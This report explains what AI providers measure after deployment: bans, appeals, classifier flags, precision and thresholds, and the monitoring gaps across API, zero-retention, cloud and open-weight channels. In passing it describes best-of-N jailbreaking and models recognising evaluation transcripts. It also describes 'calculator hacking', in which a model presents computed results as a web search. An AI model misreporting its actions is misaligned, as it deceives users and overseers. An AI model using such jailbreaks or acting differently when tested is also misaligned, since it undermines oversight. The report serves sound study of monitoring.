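# Operational metrics for deployed AI models: what providers measure about misuse, enforcement and regional usage, and what they could disclose

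## What is measured once a model is in use, and how does it differ from testing before release?

An operational metric is a measurement a company takes from real use of an AI model it has released. For example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to the first figure in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That number does not show whether misuse of Claude rose. Anthropic does not state how many accounts existed in those months, so the bans could amount to one account in ten or one in a hundred. An increase in bans could also come from more abuse, more users or better detection.

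A provider is a company that runs a model and offers it to users or businesses. Many operational metrics concern breaches of the provider's usage policy, which sets out what people may do with the model. Others concern the model's own conduct, such as how often it deceives a user who has done nothing wrong, and some only describe who the customers are.

### Five families of metric

Most of these measurements belong to one of five families:

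- Usage: who uses the model, how much, for what and where. One example is the volume of requests per region, which Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, list among the figures that governments could ask companies for.
- Detection: what the provider's systems flag or block. A flag is a signal that something may break the rules, before anyone has confirmed it; it comes from a user or from a classifier, an automated system that scores messages or accounts for possible violations. Anthropic gives no total of flags on its page, but it does split its child-safety reports by detection method. Matching uploads against known abuse material produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for uncatalogued material produced 2,018.
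- Enforcement: warnings, suspensions and bans, and the appeals against them. The 11.4 million belongs here.
- Reports to authorities: Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the same six months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of child sexual abuse material.
- Measured harm or prevalence: an estimate of how common something is among all users or conversations, whether or not the provider caught it. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

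Counting bans and reports takes less work than estimating prevalence, because a provider only has to add up records of its own actions. A prevalence estimate requires defining the condition, sampling the traffic and grading the sample, and errors can occur at each stage. That probably explains why the counts came first. *Introducing Anthropic's Transparency Hub* (Anthropic, 2025) named the metrics for the company's first periodic report: banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, NCMEC reports and government requests for data.

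Stein and colleagues divide the subject differently, into how companies build a model into products, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same division. This division follows the supply chain, so it is useful for working out who holds which information, but it has no separate category for flags and bans.

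### Tests before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model on chosen tasks or prompts before its release. Evaluators write or collect the prompts, often deliberately hard ones, and run the model on each. A person or another model grades the answers, and the evaluators report the share that failed. The result shows what the model can do, or how often it fails, on that set. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes such tests as one step in the company's safety work and monitoring usage after release as the next.

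Operational metrics measure a model in use, when users choose the prompts for their own reasons and change what they ask as they learn what the model will do. The responses come from a system that includes the model, the provider's standing instructions, its filters and any tools the model can call. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documents how providers change parts of this system without notice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024. None of the nine providers in the paper's sample published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system on offer is the one in the test results. A test result can therefore go out of date without any customer noticing, whereas an operational metric describes whatever system the provider was running at the time.

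A model that fails once in 100,000 test prompts would fail 10,000 times a day on a service that handles one billion messages a day, if the same rate held. Most evaluators would never have seen the failure in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of producing a one-in-100,000 failure even once. A single observed failure also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The usual 95% interval around one failure in 100,000 prompts runs from about one in four million to one in 18,000, which would mean roughly 250 to 56,000 failures a day on the same service.

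The sum is also valid only if test prompts resemble real messages, and most don't. Evaluators pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate in a test is often far higher than the rate in ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its mental-health tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

Testing before release can also understate how often determined users succeed. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone rewords the same forbidden request hundreds of times until a version gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, evaluators who send each prompt once would report a 1% success rate, but a user who tries 300 variations has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once.

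### How far tests and real use diverge

OpenAI's mental-health work allows a direct comparison, because the company both tested an update to its GPT-5 model and estimated the update's effect in real traffic. It published the share of test answers that complied with its standards. The failure shares here are 100% minus those figures, and the falls in the test are calculated from the failure shares.

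| Area | Failures in the test, before and after | Fall in the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests got the direction of change right in all three areas but overstated the improvement in two. OpenAI reported the change in real traffic only as a percentage fall, without the rate before or after, so outsiders cannot work out from these figures how many poor answers people still receive.

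A later OpenAI study found less favourable results for conventional tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour by the model in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For behaviours whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content, predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance. On the same categories, the study's own method was right 92% of the time. This method replays real conversations with the previous model and has the unreleased model write the next reply, so it falls between a pre-release test and an operational metric.

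One problem with conventional tests is that models can recognise them and may then behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests and 5.4% of those from real conversations.

Replay also produced some poor forecasts. For GPT-5.4 it predicted that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search, would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The rate after release was 35.2. At a billion replies a day, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to mismatches between the replay set-up and the live system, and found that changes in what users asked mattered less. This suggests that users adapting to a new model may not be the main source of error,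 though the study compared successive models in one family and left out business and API traffic.

Averaged over the 20 categories, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's measured rates would continue. This is disappointing for the replay method, but it is a good argument for measuring failure rates in real use, because the previous model's rates were already hard to improve on as a forecast.

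Testing is still needed because operational metrics record a failure only after users have encountered it, and they cannot measure an ability that no user has tried to draw out. Sampled traffic is also a poor way to find rare disasters. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives one in 200,000 messages as the lowest frequency that replay could be expected to measure in its experiments. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour that frequent would occur 5,000 times daily. To find serious behaviours that are rarer still, evaluators have to use prompts designed to provoke them.

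Jones and colleagues use test results to forecast risk after release. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did, and then extrapolate how high that probability will be for the worst prompt as the number of queries grows. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that queries after release come from the same mix as the test queries, but real users' queries may differ.

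### Counts, rates and prevalence

A count is a number of events, such as bans in six months. A rate divides the count by a denominator, such as the number of active accounts in the same period. Prevalence is the share of all accounts, users or conversations that have some property, including cases nobody detected.

The number of justified bans is roughly a product of four things:

bans = accounts × share that misuse the service × share of misusers detected × share of those banned

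Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 2% misuse it. The provider detects and bans a quarter of those, or 500,000 accounts. Six months later only 1.5% misuse the service, but the provider now detects and bans half of them, or 750,000 accounts. Bans have risen by 50% while misuse has fallen by a quarter. Bans per account have also risen by 50%, because the total number of accounts did not change. Dividing by the number of accounts corrects for growth in users, but separating a change in misuse from a change in detection requires an estimate of how common misuse is.

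The choice of denominator also matters. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages. These figures can both be right because someone who sends a hundred messages in a week, one of which shows such signs, counts fully towards the share of users but adds only one message in a hundred to the share of messages. The Decoder converted the share of users into a count of about 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. A company that wanted to reassure the public would quote the share of messages, while a critic would use the same data to quote the number of people.

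### What a provider can see

All of these figures depend on what the provider can observe, which varies with how customers reach the model. Anthropic does not break down its 11.4 million bans by channel.

A provider sees the most on a first-party service, which it runs itself, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, because it has the account, the conversation and any complaint the user makes. But privacy choices reduce the data available for research. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files.

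Other companies' software uses a model through an API, a programming interface. The provider can process the text, but its customer is the company that built the application, which deals with the users itself. In early 2024 the Center for American Progress, in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, complained that providers asked almost nothing of such customers on safety. It said monitoring of API use had historically been neglected partly because of worries about privacy and competition, and partly because it was easier to ignore. By default, OpenAI now keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results.

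Some business customers have an exemption called zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Automated checks still run, but the existing ones judge each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The provider can therefore count the requests it blocked, but it cannot reconstruct an attack spread over hundreds of requests or recheck last month's traffic with a better classifier.

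For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models in June 2026. OpenAI is testing an alternative that would send the company a narrowly defined safety signal while preserving zero retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since softened its rule. Some eligible customers can temporarily use these models without retention, although real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to them, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a longer-term plan that lets a customer keep the logs in its own cloud storage and sends the flags to the customer's staff. That may well satisfy the banks, but misuse that a customer confirms or dismisses might then never enter Anthropic's statistics.

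Many businesses rent models through a cloud company instead of directly from the model's maker. On Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), model makers have no access to the accounts where their models run. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was briefly an exception, because at launch customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the later terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon by default stores all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, may have its staff review what classifiers flag, and does not share the stored text with Anthropic. An April 2026 version of the rules allowed AWS to share anonymised classifier metrics, which would give a model maker some figures but no prompts.

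The position on Google's cloud is less clear. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* still says that customers must enable sharing of Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's retention page says the data stays with Google. One of the two is presumably out of date. For most of its own models, Google also exempts customers with a Cloud Master Agreement from prompt logging by default, so its records of flagged prompts leave out these business customers.

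Use is hardest to measure when a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, can be downloaded. Stein and colleagues note that a cloud company hosting such a model still receives the usage data, though it may not keep any. AWS, for example, exempts OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models from the storage rule it applies to OpenAI's other models. When a model runs on privately owned hardware, the hosts are small and scattered, and the developer usually sees no usage data. Copies spread through mainstream sites such as Hugging Face and through dark-web forums, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which also describes watermarks hidden in the weights and methods for inferring whether one model derives from another. These techniques can help identify a copy that somebody has already found, but they do not count its users. A developer that publishes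 its weights can report bans on its own website and API, but a low number there would be compatible with almost any amount of misuse elsewhere.

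## How do providers detect misuse?

When someone asks ChatGPT or Claude.ai for help writing malicious software, several systems may act on the request. Some act while the model is answering and others afterwards, and each produces a separate count.

### From a message to a decision

A classifier usually checks the request first. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, the most capable Claude models open to the general public, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers check all of the model's input, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

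*FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists several kinds of classifier: content filters, general language models prompted to act as judges, purpose-trained classifier models, and probes. A probe is a small model that reads the numbers a large model computes internally as it processes text. Because the large model produces these numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Google DeepMind, where the team works, has used the findings in the live version of Gemini.

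The provider chooses a threshold, and any classifier score above it counts as a flag.

A provider can flag a request without blocking it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into those it allows, those it monitors and those it blocks. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable in one of Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Opus model normally answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The metric to record here is the number of blocks, which are different from refusals, where the main model itself declines to help. Anthropic's API labels both events "refusal", so developers who want to count them separately also need to check another field, which identifies the classifier if there was one.

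OpenAI screens GPT-5.6 conversations in two automated steps, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a reasoning model then assesses them. Other classifiers can pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether it should continue. If the answer resumes, it has been flagged but not blocked.

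Providers check uploaded images by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with hashes of known child sexual abuse material. This produces a count of matches but misses material that hasn't been catalogued, so Anthropic also uses a classifier.

A single message is often not enough to reveal misuse. OpenAI explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request may look innocent unless it is read alongside faint signs of harmful intent in an earlier conversation. When OpenAI investigates organised misuse, it looks for patterns of behaviour across many exchanges, according to a company report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The unit at this stage is a flagged account or a network of accounts. Payment details could help to connect accounts, as they do in ordinary fraud detection,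 but OpenAI does not mention them in its public descriptions of enforcement. Anthropic may also ban users who have sent no harmful messages if they break its rules on supported regions.

Providers also take reports from users and outsiders. Reports probably catch little private misuse, since someone asking a model for malware has no reason to report the conversation. They should work better for things other people can see, such as shared content or the customised versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's store. A count of reports received includes mistaken and malicious ones.

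Human reviewers come next, but it is unclear how many flags reach them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, says that trained staff assess an account or conversation when the company's systems flag it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says only that staff "may review flagged content". The number of reviews could therefore be close to the number of flags or only a small fraction of it. Reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's past behaviour. They can then dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or confirm a violation.

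The provider then decides how to respond. OpenAI, for example, can warn the user, restrict what the account can do, or close it. When it bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. It investigates a smaller group of cases in more depth, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. These decisions produce the counts of warnings, bans and referrals.

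### One user, ten events

Suppose the user who wanted malware sends the request three times, and a classifier flags and blocks it each time. A reviewer looks at the case once, finds two more accounts belonging to the same person, and bans all three. The provider has recorded three flags, three blocks, one review and three bans. Added together, these make ten events, all from one person's attempts to get one piece of malware.

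One request can be blocked more than once. Anthropic warns that a user who returns to Fable after a fallback may trigger the same classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation. Opus also has its own safeguards, which can block a request already blocked on Fable.

Each count causes a different error when used in place of another. The count of blocks includes people whose questions were harmless, so it does not give the number of misusers. The count of bans leaves out anyone whom the provider blocked or warned but did not remove. Dividing July's bans by July's flags does not give the share of flags that led to a ban, because a ban in July may result from a conversation in June.

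### Why most flags can be wrong

If a provider handles 100 million conversations and 1 in 10,000 breaks the rules, 10,000 are violations and 99.99 million are harmless. A classifier with 90% recall flags 90% of the violations, and if its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations.

- Violations flagged: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000
- Harmless conversations flagged: 99,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000
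- Precision, the share of flags that are real violations: 9,000 ÷ 109,000 ≈ 8%

About eleven out of twelve of the classifier's flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies 99.9% of harmless conversations correctly. Counting all 109,000 flags as misuse would overstate misuse elevenfold.

Precision depends heavily on how rare violations are. If 1 conversation in 1,000 broke the rules, the same classifier would have a precision of about 47%, but at 1 in 100,000 it would be below 1%. We can therefore infer little about precision for biological weapons from a precision figure for spam, even if the two classifiers have identical error rates.

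Providers can reduce false positives by running a second check on the flagged conversations. A check with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would keep 8,550 of the 9,000 violations and about 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless conversations, raising precision to about 90%. The two checks together would miss 1,450 violations, compared with 1,000 for the first check alone. At five minutes per case, staff would need about 800 hours to review the remaining flags, compared with about 9,100 hours for all the original ones.

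A 1% false-positive rate is probably optimistic for the second check. The first classifier has already wrongly flagged the harmless conversations that reach it, so they tend to look like violations. When Kramár and colleagues prompted the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattacks, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. If the second check in the example had a 14% false-positive rate, about 14,000 harmless conversations would remain flagged and precision would be only 38%.

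False positives also accumulate over the life of an account. With a 0.1% false-positive rate and independent errors, a person who has 1,000 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, and a security researcher will be flagged far more often than someone who asks for recipes. This is a strong reason not to ban people for a single flag.

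### How thresholds change the counts

A provider that lowers its threshold catches more violations and flags more harmless conversations. The table compares three thresholds on the same 100 million conversations, with the same 10,000 violations and the same second check (95% recall, 1% false positives). The error rates are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags | Left after second check | Share of those that are real |
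| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 70% | 0.01% | 17,000 | 6,750 | 99% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 109,000 | 9,550 | 90% |
| Loose | 95% | 0.5% | 509,000 | 14,000 | 64% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one raises the number of flags thirtyfold and doubles the number of cases left after the second check. The loose threshold would leave the provider with 14,000 apparent violations when only 10,000 actual violations exist. If the provider banned users based on the remaining cases, its bans would also double, even though users' behaviour had not changed.

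The choice of threshold depends on which mistakes matter most to the provider. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. These weights are reasonable when attacks are very rare, but a team with other priorities would get a different number of flags from the same traffic.

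Anthropic blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it wrote that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. The same post, from the end of June, introduced a new cybersecurity classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Because of this change, any count of cybersecurity blocks would probably have gone up in July even if misuse had not.

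Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If live traffic followed the tests, a service with 100,000 such fallbacks a month would have dropped to 15,000 with no change in what its users asked.

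Anthropic also released the new biology classifier in stages, updating its own apps and developer platform on August 6, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. For a time, the same question could be blocked on one channel and answered on another. A single total for the second half of 2026 would combine all of these settings.

Block counts can also fall because legitimate users move elsewhere. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic offers the model behind Fable with fewer restrictions under the name Mythos, and that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for access. Each organisation that gains access will probably trigger many fewer false alarms on Fable. A larger share of the remaining blocks would then be correct, even if the classifier had not improved.

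### Published error rates

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected its restrictions on requests about developing AI to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. This forecast combines correct and mistaken interventions, so it gives neither precision nor a false-positive rate. At the time, the safeguard weakened Fable's answers without telling users, so their feedback would have been a poor way to find mistakes. These requests now cause a visible switch to Opus.

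Anthropic's figure for its new cybersecurity classifier is closer to a measure of recall. The classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use one technique that Amazon researchers found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. But Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to stop that technique, so the figure is weak evidence of the share of all malicious requests it catches.

Anthropic mostly publishes comparisons of false-positive rates. It reports that its classifiers for biology, AI development and attempts to copy the model's abilities had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, and it charges customers for some of the requests these classifiers block. Anthropic must have estimated the rates to rank them, but it publishes only the ranking. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that Anthropic's newer cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives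 than before. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether this means a fall from 10% to 4% or from 0.1% to 0.04%.

Anthropic's use of "false positive" is also inconsistent. In its June and August posts, the term covers harmless requests that fall inside the safety margin. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the version that followed in September, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". This definition might exclude harmless requests that Anthropic meant to block as a precaution. The company could then widen its safety margin and still report fewer false positives, and it reports both for Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5 at launch. Both statements may be correct, but a reduction in false positives under this definition doesn't help users whose harmless questions fall inside the wider margin.

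The original classifiers blocked a lot of harmless material in some fields. Vals AI, an outside company that benchmarks models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a standard set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the classifiers had blocked, and 55.56% when Vals counted the blocks as failures. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions. Across all of Vals' tests, the same change in scoring lowered the result by only 0.22 percentage points, so the overall block rate can be low even when the rate for chemists or biologists is very high. The test took place before the August update, so the rate for biology should now be lower.

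Google DeepMind's paper reports the most complete error rates of these sources, but they come from test sets. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and 26% of conversations in which the harmful purpose emerged only over several messages. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, a 0.7% false-positive rate and 91.4% recall would produce about 700,000 false flags and 9,100 correct ones, a precision of 1.3%.

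That calculation is too pessimistic about a complete system. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model, though the margins of error were wide. Google's live system may also use different thresholds, and much of its traffic looks less like hacking than code does. Still, the paper gives separate error rates for ordinary prompts, difficult harmless prompts and attacks, which is much more informative than a single accuracy figure.

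OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also contains error rates for disallowed content. The company runs those tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, so the results don't measure how often it detects misuse in the deployed system.

Recall in live use is hard for any provider to measure because it depends on how many violations went unnoticed. In the example with 90% recall, the 99.9 million unflagged conversations contain 1,000 missed violations. Reviewers picking from these conversations at random would have to read about 100,000, on average, to find one violation. Precision takes much less work to estimate. A random sample of 1,000 flags would contain about 83 real violations, and a provider that already reviews its flags has most of the data it needs.

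## What do counts of banned accounts and appeals show?

Anthropic has published figures for four half-years on the accounts it banned, the appeals it received and the bans it reversed on appeal (overturns). The figures start with the second half of 2024, which Anthropic (2025) reported in February 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
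| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's totals. They are approximate because the company rounds its totals and because someone who loses an account in late June may not appeal until July.

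Between the last two periods, the number of bans grew by a factor of 7.9, appeals by a factor of 7.7 and overturned bans by a factor of about 25. Anthropic did not explain the jump in bans or the much higher success rate of appeals when it published the latest figures.

### Why bans rose almost eightfold

Growth in users is the obvious explanation, and Anthropic's revenue provides a rough check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including about $16.3 billion in the first half. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue was between those of the quarters before and after it, revenue grew roughly three to six times from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Bans grew faster, though not by a huge margin.

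However, revenue is a poor measure of the number of accounts, because free accounts bring in nothing and one large business can bring in as much as thousands of subscribers. The number of bans also doesn't simply follow the size of the service. Bans fell by 37% between the first two periods, when Claude was very unlikely to be losing users.

Abuse may also have become more common. Anthropic estimated in the filing for its stock-market listing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 to $2.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). That is a substantial amount, but without an estimate for 2025 we can't tell whether it grew.

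Unlike the ban count, the filing's figure includes customers whose access Anthropic limited without ending it, and it gives the most weight to those who spent the most. If the same share applied to the first half of the year, it would equal $70 to $100 per banned account. A few thousand large customers could account for almost all of that money, with millions of free accounts contributing nothing.

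Fake accounts created in bulk could quickly raise the count. If Anthropic bans a seller's 1,000 accounts, then bans the 1,000 that replace them, the count rises by 2,000 for one offender. *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes a trade in accounts on shopping sites and Telegram, including some advertised as having already passed an identity check. Anthropic also warned in its filing that banned users may return through replacement accounts.

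The share of bans that were appealed remained at 3.5%, which is some evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. If nearly all of the ten million additional bans had hit throwaway accounts whose owners never appeal, the number of appeals would have stayed near 52,000, or about 0.5% of bans. Either many of the additional bans affected people who cared about their accounts, or the operators of fake accounts also appeal. The second is possible, because ready-made appeals have circulated for years. TMTPost describes a template from August 2024 in which the user claims to be an American on a business trip to China.

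Distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another, probably accounted for only a small share of bans. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, according to TMTPost. Even 100,000 such bans would be less than 1% of all bans in the first half of 2026.

Better detection is harder to rule out. TMTPost reports that Anthropic began asking some users for a passport or other government document in April 2026, so at least one new check started during the period of the jump. The company expanded its detection systems again in August and September, which was too late to affect the 11.4 million but will probably raise the next figure.

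Anthropic has also broadened its description of what counts as a violation. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it banned accounts for breaching its usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported regions policy. It did not say whether it had changed what it counted or whether the earlier totals already included bans for these other reasons.

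Anthropic may well have been banning people who logged in from China before the new wording appeared, since the 2024 appeal template would have had little purpose otherwise. The new wording could therefore describe an old practice. It is also unlikely to have caused the eightfold rise in bans, because it first appeared with the figures for the second half of 2025, when bans roughly doubled, and was still in place when the larger rise came. A policy can have delayed effects, though, particularly if the company needs new tools to enforce it.

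The rules changed again on November 12, 2026, when a new usage policy took effect, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The new policy prohibits networks of fake websites meant to influence search results and AI answers, but drops the blanket ban on personalised targeting of voters. The count for the second half of 2026 will therefore cover two sets of rules.

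These explanations could all be true, and their effects multiply. If the number of accounts, the share of them misusing Claude and the share of misusers detected each doubled, bans would rise eightfold. Anthropic's published data can't show how much each factor contributed, because it doesn't include the reasons for the bans or the number of active accounts. The 11.4 million figure by itself is therefore not good evidence that misuse of Claude rose sharply or that Anthropic's enforcement became eight times better.

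### What a successful appeal means

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, up from about 3% in the previous two periods. Users appealed only 3.5% of bans, so 10.6% is not the error rate for all bans, and the published totals are consistent with very different numbers of mistakes.

| Assumptions about January–June 2026 | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
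| --- | --- | --- |
| Every wrongly banned user appealed, and Anthropic corrected every mistake | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| Bans without an appeal were wrong as often as bans with one, and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| One in 20 wrongly banned users appealed, and Anthropic corrected half of those mistakes | 1.7 million | 15% |

People who appeal are probably not typical of banned users. A paying subscriber with a year of saved conversations has more reason to appeal than someone who opened a free account yesterday and can open another. People who know they broke the rules may also be less likely to appeal, which would make mistaken bans more common among appeals than among bans in general. But a wrongly banned user may give up because the notice gives no specific reason to dispute.

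Anthropic also rules on appeals against its own bans. A company that rejected every appeal would report an overturn rate of zero, which might look like perfect accuracy. The rise to 10.6% could come from more mistaken bans, more generous or better-staffed reviews, or a change in the mix of bans. A user can disprove a mistaken age or location with a document, but it's much harder to prove that a suspicious question about malware had an innocent purpose. If identity checks led to more bans over age or location, appeals would succeed more often even if the overall quality of bans hadn't changed.

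Some overturns may be mistakes. TMTPost describes a forum user who used the template to recover an account that had been idle for eight months. Another user opened a replacement account while waiting for an appeal, and Anthropic banned it within a minute of its upgrade to a paid plan. Anthropic later restored the original account with an apology, and the same payment card and network connection worked without trouble. Other users waited months for a reply, and one got an account back by writing only "I use it for coding."

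These are forum stories, and many of the posters were apparently in mainland China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic could therefore have reversed some bans that its regional rules justified, so even the 42,000 overturns don't establish a minimum number of wrongful bans.

An outside reviewer could estimate the share of wrongful bans much better from a random sample of all bans, including those without an appeal, than from appeals alone. If 10% of bans were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would normally give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true figure. The reviewer would need to see the evidence behind each ban and apply a consistent standard.

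### The complaints of autumn 2026

In late October 2026, users reported that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport for an identity check. The best report is *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, which gathered complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram.

One of the users was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. This person had a four-year visa and a paid subscription, and Anthropic had taken a payment two days before the ban. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans, and another user appealed without success.

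Anthropic's policy on supported regions lists places and doesn't mention nationality, so it would be hard to justify banning people who live in supported countries solely because of their passports. There may have been other reasons for the bans. Meduza also found that some users with Chinese passports had passed the check, although Anthropic doesn't support China either. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) adds only the company's general explanation that it verifies identities for security and compliance.

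The user in Georgia published Anthropic's letter about the ban, which cited "a large number of signals" that violated the usage policy without naming a violation. If the real reason was the user's passport, even a breakdown of bans by stated reason would have put this case in the wrong category. TMTPost describes a user in mainland China who had expected for more than a year to lose the account over location, but Anthropic's stated reason for the ban was that the user seemed to be under 18. That ban may have been correct under the regional rules but wrong on the only ground Anthropic gave, and it isn't clear how a count of wrongful bans should treat it.

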